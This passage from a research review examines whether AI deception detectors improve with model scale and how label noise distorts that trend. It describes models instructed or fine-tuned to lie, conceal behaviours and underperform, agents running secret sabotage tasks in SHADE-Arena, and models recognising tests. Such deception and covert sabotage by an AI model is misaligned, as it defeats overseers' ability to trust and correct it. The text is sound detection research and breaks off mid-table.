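Gemma 2 has no score on the capability index, but the other three models that write no reasoning are in the weaker group. The judge's average rises from 0.81 on the weaker group to 0.96 on the stronger one with these three included, and only from 0.91 to 0.96 without them, so they account for about two thirds of the improvement. The judge also gives only a weak bound on g for models that write no reasoning. Its score of 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B implies only that g is at least 0.06, although this model lied almost every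 time it was told to in the experiments by Vaugrante and colleagues.

Scores also vary with probe design. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instruction pairs. The median score fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, but scores for individual models changed much more. Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82, and Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92. Rewording the "did you lie?" question lowered that probe's score on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.87 to as little as 0.73. These shifts are as large as the gap between the weaker and stronger groups, so comparing two or three models gives very little evidence about the effect of scale.

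Detectors can also score worse when the labels are better. The researchers also fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide behaviours such as inventing citations, and kept only responses in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour it was denying. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these lies for the Apollo probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the classifier.

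Part of the Apollo probe's drop comes from its cut-off, since its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The judge still scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected responses based on the reasoning in them, which favours a judge that reads that reasoning. The experiment used only two closely related base models, so it can't show whether detection of trained lies improves with capability.

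### A trend small enough for noise to explain

*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) tested linear probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a correlation of 0.81, so size accounted for about two thirds of the variation.

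The models span about two and a half tenfold increases in size. If the largest model scored 0.90, the trend implies a score of 0.77 to 0.80 for the smallest, depending on whether the 5% gain per tenfold increase is in points or relative. If the probe's true AUROC were 0.90 on every model and the largest model always did what its label said, a compliance difference of about 0.7 in the smallest model would produce the entire trend. Many models in the compliance experiments had differences well below 0.7. A slope this shallow is therefore weak evidence of anything other than noise unless each model's compliance is known, though this calculation doesn't show that noise caused the trend.

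The choice of layer had a much larger effect than model size. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 78% on one set of questions about hazardous knowledge, to 0.91, which implies a single-layer score of about 0.51. It raised AUROC by 29% on an insider-trading scenario, to 0.953. Nordby and colleagues found that the best layer varies between models and that the direction for deception rotates gradually from layer to layer. A study that reads one fixed layer in every model could therefore find a trend with size only because that layer suits the larger models.

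One of their test sets is Harm Pressure, and the audit by Cooney and colleagues disputed many of its labels. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.77 on the audited answers. The combined probe scored 0.909 on Harm Pressure questions. If its test labels were similar to the audited ones, either most of the disputed labels were right or the probe was detecting something other than lying, such as the harmful framing of the question.

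### Agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured sabotage instead of false answers. Their main test is SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent carries out a task for a user. In half of the episodes, the system prompt also gives the agent a secret second task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to pay friends back for a holiday, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to an account the user never mentioned. After each step, the researchers insert the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

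The researchers train the probes on a separate set of about 163,000 transcripts, the same for every subject model, so a subject model's disobedience can't make the training labels wrong. For the test, a judge marks the first step that serves the secret task, and that step and all later ones count as positive. The researchers leave out episodes that have a secret task but no marked step.

The exclusion matters a great deal for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, which started the secret task in 66 of 206 episodes. The largest Qwen3.5 model started it in 349 of 350. If episodes had been labelled by instruction, two thirds of the small model's "sabotage" episodes would have contained no sabotage. The table shows how often each model started the secret task, and the share of positive steps that the best of four probes caught when it flagged 1% of the other steps.

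| Model | Started the secret task | Steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 32% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | about 93% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | about 97% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano (30 billion) | about 90% | 23.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super (120 billion) | 85% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (550 billion) | 86% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 64.5% |

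In the Qwen3.5 family, compliance and detection at first rise together with model size, as the label-noise explanation predicts, but detection levels off at 27 billion parameters. The two don't rise together in the Nemotron family, where the smallest model started the secret task slightly more often than the two larger ones, yet the probes caught far fewer of its steps.

Errors in the step labels could explain the gap between model sizes only if they were very large. If the probe's true catch rate on Qwen3.5-2B's sabotage steps were 73%, the same as for the largest Qwen3.5 model, more than four fifths of the small model's positive steps would have to be mislabelled to produce the measured 14%. That could happen only if the judge had mistaken the model's confused actions for sabotage. The model was probably confused at times, since it completed only 12 of the 66 secret tasks it started. But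 failed attempts still count as attempts, and the later steps are correctly labelled positive because the inserted question covers the whole conversation. For the smallest Nemotron model to match the largest, about half of its positive steps would have to be mislabelled.

In an audit, a judge that also saw the agent's reasoning agreed with the original labels on 97.3% of steps, after weighting by how common each label is. The judge wrongly marked honest steps as sabotage in at most 0.14% of cases, but the researchers report that rate only for the largest model in each family. The smallest models, where errors would matter most, need the same check.

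A simpler explanation is that small models don't understand the inserted question well. Rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by no more than 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. Including the model's earlier reasoning in the text lowered the probes' AUROC on the smallest Nemotron model by 0.13 to 0.17.

The same researchers ran another test with much better labels. They asked each model an MMLU question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint from a supposed answer key and collected cases where the model changed its answer. This confirms what the model believed beforehand and what it did, so few wrong labels can come from ignorance or disobedience. Detection was still weakest on Qwen3.5-2B and the smallest Nemotron model, and one probe scored near the maximum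 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

This is the best evidence among these studies that lies are harder to detect in very small models for reasons other than label noise, but it suggests a threshold rather than steady improvement with scale. The smallest Nemotron model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so the threshold seems to depend on the number of active parameters rather than the total. A small model may also change its answer without representing that the hint was the reason, in which case the probe would have no lie to find.

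### Lie detectors used in training

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* measures the result of training a model with a probe's help, which reflects the probe's accuracy only indirectly. When developers train a model on people's preferences between pairs of responses, a careless reviewer may prefer a convincing lie to an honest answer, which teaches the model to lie. The researchers use a probe to send suspicious responses to an expensive reviewer who more reliably prefers the truth, and the rest to a cheap one who is easier to fool. They then train the model on these preferences and count the deceptive responses that the probe fails to flag.

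When the probe's cut-off was set to catch 99% of deceptive responses in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The Qwen models followed the same pattern. The trends were noisier, especially for Qwen, at cut-offs that caught fewer than 80% of deceptive responses.

In the main experiments, each of the probe's training examples pairs a truthful and a deceptive reply that the researchers had before the experiments began. A small model's failure to lie on request therefore can't have affected the training labels, so it can't explain this trend.

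The rate of undetected deception also doesn't measure how well a probe separates lies from honest answers. If the probe had still caught 99% of deceptive responses after training, the rate couldn't have exceeded 1%. Rates of 34% and 14% mean that the probe missed at least those shares of the trained models' deceptive responses. Training had moved the models toward lies the probe doesn't catch. The smaller models may have ended up worse because their probes were weaker to begin with, or because the models learned differently from the same rewards, and the overall rate doesn't separate the two explanations.

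Label errors can enter again at the end of the process, when a judge decides which of the trained model's responses are deceptive. Results from the two judge prompts compared earlier differed by as much as 16.5 percentage points for one model, and the fall from 34% to 14% is only 20 points. A judge that was stricter with small models than with large ones could explain a good part of that fall, although nothing in the results suggests such a bias.

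Probes trained on prewritten replies can also work poorly on a model's own replies. When the researchers trained a probe on text by other models and applied it to the responses of an 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the strictest cut-offs. Changing the topic of the training data also increased false positives. With cut-offs that caught 90% of deceptive replies, a probe trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of truthful replies for Llama 70B and 1.9% for Qwen 32B. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. Prewritten text removes the errors that arise when a model doesn't follow its instructions, but a probe's score on it may be a poor guide to how well the probe detects the subject model's own lies.

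## Scaling results with the same labels for every model

When every model reads the same text with the same labels, a weak model's failure to follow instructions can't make its labels wrong. If scores still rise with model size, something other than compliance must be raising them. Such studies are therefore a useful check on results like those of Cooney and colleagues, in which models were instructed to lie and all four detectors did better on the more capable ones.

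### Pairs that differ in one detail

In the largest such study, Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The models came from five families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on between 32 and a million labelled examples.

The six datasets consist of matched pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. The labels come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so no language model writes or judges the sentences. The test statements cover different kinds of fact from the training statements. The last column gives the effect of doubling the model's size in the Qwen2.5 family.

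| Task | What differs within a pair | Source of the label | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | the fact stated | database | 0.86 |
| sycophancy | the claim a user makes, which the assistant then confirms | database | 0.75 |
| general harm | the words that make a request harmful or harmless | which version Claude wrote as harmful | 0.75 |
| jailbreak | the same, inside text meant to make a model comply | the same | 0.87 |
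| prompt injection | the same, inside data that an AI agent reads | the same | 0.88 |
| policy violation | the rule that the content may break | human votes, listed categories and language models | 0.89 |

The truth task is the one mentioned earlier, on which probe error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. With a million labels for each of the seven models, the errors lie close to one curve:

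probe error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

N is the number of parameters in billions. No model was more than 0.012 from the curve. The error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both kinds of probe that Wu and Wei tried. The models only had to read, so this is strong evidence that probe scores can rise with size even when compliance doesn't contribute.

The error falls as models get larger, but how fast it falls is less certain. On the truth task, doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Comparisons of only two sizes are especially unreliable. When Wu and Wei fitted the curve to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, the exponent ranged from 0.57 to −0.08, so in one pair the larger model had the higher error. The estimates became stable only when the sizes spanned a factor of about ten.

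### What the models know

Labels that are identical for every model can still be less accurate about a small model's beliefs than about a large model's. Wu and Wei sampled obscure subjects as well as famous ones, and a small model will often not have learned where Bruce Darnell served.

Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts and nothing about the rest, and a probe reads this knowledge perfectly. The probe can then rank a false statement above a true one only if the model knows neither fact, and in that case it is still right half the time. Its error is therefore (1 − k)²/2. An error of 0.18 corresponds to knowing 40% of the facts, and 0.056 to knowing 67%. The whole trend on the truth task could come from larger models knowing more, even if they don't represent what they know any more clearly.

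Wu and Wei meant the sycophancy dataset to exclude errors caused by a model's ignorance. They kept a pair of statements only if the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B accepted the true one and rejected the false one. If ignorance explained why error fell with model size on the truth task, error on the sycophancy task should have changed little with size. Instead, it fell faster than on the truth task.

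The filter is weak, though. Of roughly 576,000 truth pairs, 71,708 (12%) passed, whereas random "yes" or "no" answers would pass 25%. The small model may therefore have passed many of these pairs by luck, while larger models knew the answers.

General harm is better evidence, because recognizing harm requires little knowledge of obscure facts. In one pair of requests, the harmful one is about which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless one is about stage money. On the fitted curve, the error falls from about 0.07 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to about 0.01 for the largest. Larger models probably understand the purpose of such requests better, which would make the distinction easier to read from their activations. That is a real difference between the models, although it may not extend to lying.

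### Small models need more labels

The error also depends on the number of training labels, D. Wu and Wei's label law describes how it falls from 0.5, which is guessing, towards the lowest error the model can reach, its floor:

probe error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × H / (D + H)

H is the number of labels that brings the probe halfway from guessing to its floor. On the truth task, H was about 8,200 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for the one with 72 billion. In between, H fell roughly with the square root of model size, though not at every step. The 7-billion model needed about twice as many labels as the 3-billion model.

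This matters for noisy training labels, because n of them are worth about g²n clean ones. At a compliance difference of 0.58, the smallest model would need about 24,000 labels to get halfway and the largest about 700. The next table applies the label law to both models, with the same noise in each and correct test labels.

| Training labels | 0.5 billion, clean | 0.5 billion, noisy | 72 billion, clean | 72 billion, noisy |
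|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With 10,000 labels or more, noise lowers AUROC more for the small model. With 1,000, it lowers AUROC more for the large model, but only because the small model's probe is barely better than guessing even without noise. So small models are the least able to make up for noisy labels, and their labels are also likely to be noisier if they follow instructions less often.

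These figures shouldn't be applied directly to deception probes. The constant that sets H was about 30 times as large for truth as for prompt injection, and it also depends on the probe. The figures above are for a probe that reads every layer and token. A simpler probe, which reads only the last token at one layer, got halfway with about 1,800 labels on the smallest model and 15 on the largest.

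### Errors in shared test labels

Test labels can be wrong even when every model is scored against the same ones. A constant error rate adds a fixed amount to the measured error, which flattens a power law, sets a floor under it, and hides some of the improvement with size. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, each doubling of size would appear to multiply the error on the truth task by 0.89 for the smallest models and 0.92 for the largest, instead of 0.86.

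Wu and Wei looked for such a floor by fitting curves that allow for one. The fitted floor was zero on five tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violation, the task with the least reliable labels. For that task, one of the fits allowed values up to 0.023. If 2.3% of the labels in each class were wrong, correcting for them would raise the exponent from 0.16 to about 0.22, the same as for truth. Noisy labels could therefore explain why policy violation had the shallowest slope of the six tasks.

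An error floor only reveals label errors that the probe can't predict. In the general harm dataset, an automatic check flagged at least one label in 5.26% of pairs, and Wu and Wei kept those pairs. If one label in each flagged pair were wrong in a way unrelated to the probe's score, the error couldn't fall below about 0.026. The fitted error for the largest model is about 0.01, so either most of the flagged labels are right or the probe learned to make the same mistakes.

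### Recognising a test

Safety researchers worry that a model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Two studies of whether larger models represent this more clearly reached opposite conclusions. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such law in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion.

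The two studies used nearly the same method. At each layer, the probe is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of contrasting examples, one about testing and one about ordinary use. The researchers then applied the probe to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as coming from a test or from deployment. Each prompt has the same label for every model, so compliance can't have produced either result.

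Manek's results are below. A depth near 0 means the best layer was near the start of the network, and 1 is the last layer. The final column gives the model's accuracy when Manek asked it to classify the prompts.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
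| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The steady fall in Gemma 2 and the dip at Qwen 7B are too large to be sampling error, but the difference between Qwen 14B and 32B could easily be due to it.

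The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 and found no rise with size, but they left it out of the main analysis because its pattern was anomalous and earlier work had reported that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek checked for this directly and found that no model could complete the test prompts from memory, and that every model predicted them less well than similar prompts from the same dataset. This is good evidence against simple memorisation and weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. Of the model families that Chaudhary and colleagues list for their main analysis, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and its largest model didn't follow the family's pattern.

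Their measure also makes weak probes look better than they are. It is the AUROC's distance from 0.5, in either direction, at the layer where that distance is largest. If layers were independent, a useless probe tested on 200 prompts of each kind would typically score about 0.06 on a model with 24 layers and 0.08 on one with 80. Real layers are correlated, so deeper models gain less than this, but the measure still favours larger models.

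In Qwen 14B the best layer for the probe was the first of 48. Manek records activations as they enter each layer, so these were taken before the model had combined any token with the ones around it. A score averaged over the prompt can then reflect only which tokens the prompt contains, and Manek's AUROC of 0.754 for this model may therefore measure vocabulary rather than any awareness of being tested. Manek suggests that the best layer may come earlier in larger models because they represent the context of a prompt more abstractly.

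Other evidence suggests that such probes respond to superficial features. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. When she rewrote chat messages in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probes classified 94.5% of them as tests. They detected none of the test prompts written as conversation.

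After training on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on rewritten chat messages fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised every conversational test prompt. But those prompts all came from one dataset, so the new probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. The experiment covers only one model, so it can't show whether sensitivity to format grows with model size, but it shows that correct, identical labels don't guarantee that a probe detects the property they name.

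In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify 500 transcripts as tests or real use. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, and instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The transcripts and labels were the same for every model, but the scores came from the models' answers rather than a probe, so they could also depend on how well each model followed the instruction to classify. In Manek's version of this task, Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer only 60% of the time, although its probe had the highest AUROC of all 11 models. Some of the gain from size and tuning may therefore come from better instruction following.

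Format also affects the results. The best AUROC that Nayan and colleagues measured was 0.714 on the transcripts but 0.622 on prompts from Devbunova's dataset. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

### Reading another model's lies

Researchers can apply the same control to deception by collecting honest and deceptive responses from one model and feeding them to all the others.

One set of tests used the same labeled responses for every model. Llama 3.3 70B had written the responses, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released. The tests ran them through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and used separate probes for each model. On the roleplaying responses, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.86 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.91 for the 3-billion and 0.94 for the 8-billion. The five models didn't have to lie themselves, so better compliance can't explain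 the rise.

But the probes didn't transfer to other kinds of deception. Across 30 tests on datasets the probes weren't trained on, the average AUROC was 0.47. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on deliberate underperformance scored between 0.16 and 0.27, so they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. Model size made no consistent difference. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the lowest score and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest.

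By contrast, when the probes were trained and tested on deliberate underperformance, they scored at least 0.99 on every model, including the smallest. They probably benefited from a shortcut, since knowing only which question bank an item came from was enough for an AUROC of 0.946 on these responses. A score this close to 1 on a 1-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that the model represents deception, and it leaves almost no room for a trend with model size.

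The method's larger drawback is that the model reads lies instead of telling them. To lie, a model has to choose a false answer when it has the true one available. A model reading the same lie may represent only that the statement is false, or that it sounds unlike the rest of the conversation. If the model doesn't know the fact, it may represent neither.

The text is also less familiar to some models than to others. Responses by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model are probably more predictable to an 8-billion-parameter model from a similar Llama generation than to a 1-billion-parameter one, and a probe may detect that difference.

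### Other differences between small and large models

Reading the same layer in every model can create part of a trend with model size. Wu and Wei found that on the truth task, the best single layer in every Qwen2.5 model was between 64 and 80% of the way through the network. Reading the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 in the smallest model and by 0.018 in the largest. The error therefore fell by 0.066 more from the smallest model to the largest when they read the last layer than when they read each model's best layer. In Manek's experiment, a fixed late layer would instead tend to favour the small models.

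Larger models also have more layers, so a probe that reads every layer gets more input. Wu and Wei controlled for this by comparing three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers. Averaged over the six tasks, the larger model's error was about 30% lower, as the power law predicts from the parameter counts, so the number of layers doesn't explain the trend.

The amount of training also affects probe error. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 7B at several points during pre-training. With a million labels, the error on the truth task fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model, although the number of parameters stayed the same. Later training to follow instructions lowered it to 0.096. If a small model and a large one had different amounts or kinds of training, a comparison between them measures those differences as well as the difference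 in size.

The examples used to train a probe can change the apparent trend with model size. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed. They seemed to do worse on larger models, but this was because the training data was too narrow. After Kumar added more varied styles to it, probes on both the 4-billion and 27-billion models reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen.

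Kumar also tested whether the probes simply track a model's uncertainty about its next token, which could easily change with model size. Removing the part of the score predictable from uncertainty changed AUROC by at most 0.004, so those probes are not simply tracking uncertainty.

Detectors that read only text can learn which model wrote it. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, trained classifiers on numerical summaries of text to detect deliberate underperformance. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the test mixed responses from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive responses came from the same model. The classifiers could also tell two models apart when both were honest.

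This could affect any detector trained on answers pooled from models of several sizes. Suppose researchers pool equal numbers of answers from the 2-billion and 80-billion models in the earlier example and label each answer correctly. Half the prompts ask for a lie, and 31% of the small model's answers and 50% of the large model's are lies. A detector that identified only which model wrote each answer would have an AUROC of 0.60.

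Lin and colleagues found a related problem when they used a trusted language model as a monitor. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66. Weak models make more honest mistakes, so it would raise more false alarms on them. Its measured performance would then improve with the capability of the monitored models, even if every label were correct and every model lied equally often.

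## Checking what the model did and relabelling

Researchers who want to study each model's own lies, instead of prewritten ones, have to check its answers. For factual questions, the check has four steps:

1. Ask the question several times under a neutral prompt, with varied wording, and record the answer the model settles on.
2. Ask it again under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to lie, and save the activations from those two responses.
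3. Compare both responses with the neutral answer and with the answer key.
4. Keep, drop or relabel each response.

| Neutral prompt | Told to be honest | Told to lie | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | wrong | the model knew the answer and lied | keep both responses |
| right | right | right | it ignored the instruction to lie | drop both, or relabel the last one as honest |
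| right | right | refusal or no clear answer | it declined, or its output broke down | drop both and report the count |
| right | wrong | right or wrong | its knowledge is unstable, or it lied unprompted | drop both |
| wrong, always the same | the same wrong answer | right | it may have lied by saying something true | keep both for belief labels, otherwise drop both |
| wrong, always the same | the same wrong answer | the same wrong answer | it gave its sincere answer twice | drop both, or relabel the last one as honest for belief labels |
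| varies | any | any | it has no settled answer | drop both |

Dropping both responses keeps the lies and the honest answers on the same questions. If a researcher dropped only the failed lie, a probe could gain accuracy by recognising which questions the model never lied about. Relabelling keeps more data and supplies the honest answers needed for the within-instruction test.

The label has to describe the same response the probe reads, because a model may lie on one attempt and not on the next. Ren and colleagues ran their pressure prompts ten times. Qwen2.5-0.5B lied in 15.4% of scenarios on a single run, and at least once in ten runs in 41.1% of them. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 49.2% and 61.9%. Labels taken from a separate run would therefore probably be wrong about a larger share of the small model's lies than of the large model's.

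An answer key can also mislead when the model writes more than an answer, as with the false sum that Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on to correct. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of a Harm Pressure question in which they told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so to disrupt their plan. A more capable model might leave out that admission, so the answer key could produce correct labels for a large model but incorrect ones for a small model.

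### What researchers check in practice

Published studies apply different parts of this procedure. An early one, *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), built a lie detector from a model's answers to unrelated questions. The largest recent one, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families as part of a research programme at Anthropic. The models themselves told most of the lies in this dataset, in 12 kinds of situation.

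| Study | Check that the model knows the answer | Check that it lied | Treatment of failed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | one correct answer to a plain question | search the response for the correct answer | drop |
| Cacioli | one correct answer under an ordinary prompt | compare the letter with the key | count as non-compliance |
| *Caught in the Act* | none described | another model reads the argument | filter out |
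| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | correct answer under a neutral prompt | none described | keep the instruction label |
| Ren and colleagues | consistent answers to three or five neutral questions | a program compares the extracted claims | count as honest, evasive or without a belief |
| Hopkins and colleagues | a neutral question | look for a contradiction, then ask a GPT-5 judge | relabel |

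One correct answer on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of knowledge. In Cacioli's first experiment, Llama-3-8B answered 27.4% of the ten-option physics questions correctly. If its guesses were spread evenly over the options, about 29% of those correct answers were lucky. In psychology, where it scored 57.6%, the same calculation gives about 8%. A lucky guess easily turns into a wrong answer when the prompt changes, so some of Llama's higher apparent compliance in physics probably came from guessing. Asking each question three times with the options reordered, and keeping only those answered correctly every time, would remove nearly all lucky guesses, because a pure guess is right three times in a row only once in a thousand.

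Even when a model knows the answer, a change from right to wrong doesn't prove that it meant to avoid the right answer. In Cacioli's results for law questions, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 150 of 500 correctly under the ordinary prompt, and 18 of those answers became wrong when it was prompted to underperform. A rule that judges each answer separately would label all 18 as deliberate underperformance. But 21 wrong answers also became right, so Qwen's accuracy rose slightly, and the 18 changes look like the ordinary effect of rewording a prompt.

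Hopkins and colleagues had the same problem with sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They first labelled an answer as sycophantic if it moved towards the user's opinion after the prompt mentioned that opinion. But mentioning an opinion also moved some answers at random, in either direction, and the rule labelled the random moves towards the opinion as sycophantic too.

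Counting changes in both directions is an easy way to detect this. A researcher can also add a control prompt that changes the wording without asking for bad answers, such as the one in Cacioli's experiment that described a high-stakes test and close scrutiny. The share of right answers that become wrong under such a prompt estimates how many apparent lies would occur without any instruction to lie. Researchers need this estimate for every model, because small models may be more sensitive to wording.

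Checking free text is harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues searched each response for the reference answer, and found this method accurate when they checked several hundred cases by hand. It would still misjudge a response such as "Many people say Paris, but the capital is Lyon", which contains the right answer but asserts a wrong one. *Caught in the Act* used a language model to read and filter the arguments, because models of different sizes follow instructions differently. All the models followed instructions less well when they had to argue for a wrong option. The filter therefore probably removed more deceptive arguments than honest ones, and more from the small models than from the large ones, but the paper doesn't report how many were left.

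### Checking what the model believed

A model that contradicts its neutral answer is lying only if it still believes that answer when it does so. Role-play makes this doubtful. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which a secret agent has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini wrote stage directions around its denial, beginning with "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction.

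One possible test of the labels is to remove the pressure and ask the model again. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, asking whether its earlier statement was true in wording meant to take it out of its role. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had marked as clearly honest or clearly a lie. This is evidence that the statements labelled as lies are ones the model doesn't endorse. But an actor who steps out of a role would also admit that the lines were false, so the test can't distinguish lying from playing a role.

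A model's written reasoning can be more direct evidence. Cooney and colleagues trained Qwen models to hide a behaviour or belief, then used the models' reasoning to verify that they were lying. In one example, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

The team had trained the models on such reasoning, so the models might have been imitating it. The team therefore tested whether the belief also affected tasks unlike the training data. One task asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Qwen 3.5 27B used the gender it had been trained to assume in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions, which included a maths problem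 disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't score 100% on these tasks, because it can often give an acceptable answer without using the belief. Still, the test revealed weaknesses in earlier work. A model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

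All of these checks are partly circular. Smith and colleagues point out that asking a model what it believes won't work in a setting where it is keeping up a lie, so researchers have to infer the belief from what it does in other settings. Cooney and colleagues argue that proving a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection. A test set with verified beliefs can therefore contain only lies that some method has already caught.

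The circularity is worst when the detector and the verification use the same evidence, as when a judge looks for lies in the same reasoning that was used to confirm them. Smith and colleagues note that labelling from reasoning alone also counts any deception the model doesn't write out as benign, so a detector that catches only written-out deception could get a perfect score.

Using different evidence for the labels and the detector, such as translation tasks to confirm the belief and activations to detect the lie, removes the direct overlap, but the test set still contains only lies that some method could catch. Cooney and colleagues say it is unknown whether lies that one method can verify are also easier for other methods to detect. If they are, verified test sets overstate every detector's performance. The overstatement could also vary with model size. If a small model reasons less clearly,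 a strict filter might keep only its most obvious lies, which would make its lies in general look easier to detect than they are.

Researchers can also supply the belief themselves. Pacchiardi and colleagues put facts the model couldn't have known into the prompt, such as the city where an invented person lives, so that any other answer would be an unambiguous lie, but a probe may then read the fact from the prompt. Researchers can instead train the model on documents that treat a false claim as true. Smith and colleagues used to think this might solve the problem, but a researcher still has to check whether the model accepted the claim, using the same methods as for any other belief. Smith and colleagues favour beliefs that change what a model does as well as what it says, like the belief about the user's gender.

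### What dropping failures costs

Filtering leaves different sets of questions for different models, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge about their own datasets. A comparison across model sizes then reflects differences in the questions as well as in the models.

Suppose a researcher gives a small and a large model the same 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. The small model knows the answers to 400 easy and 100 hard questions, and when told to lie, it does so on 60% of the questions it knows in each group. The large model knows 500 easy and 400 hard answers and lies on 98% of each. After dropping the questions a model doesn't know or didn't lie on, the researcher has 300 questions for the small model, 80% of them easy, and 882 for the large model, 56% of them easy.

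Suppose also that the probe works equally well on both models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.80 on hard ones, and that label errors are non-differential. Different ways of handling the failures give these results:

| Method | Questions, small / large | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
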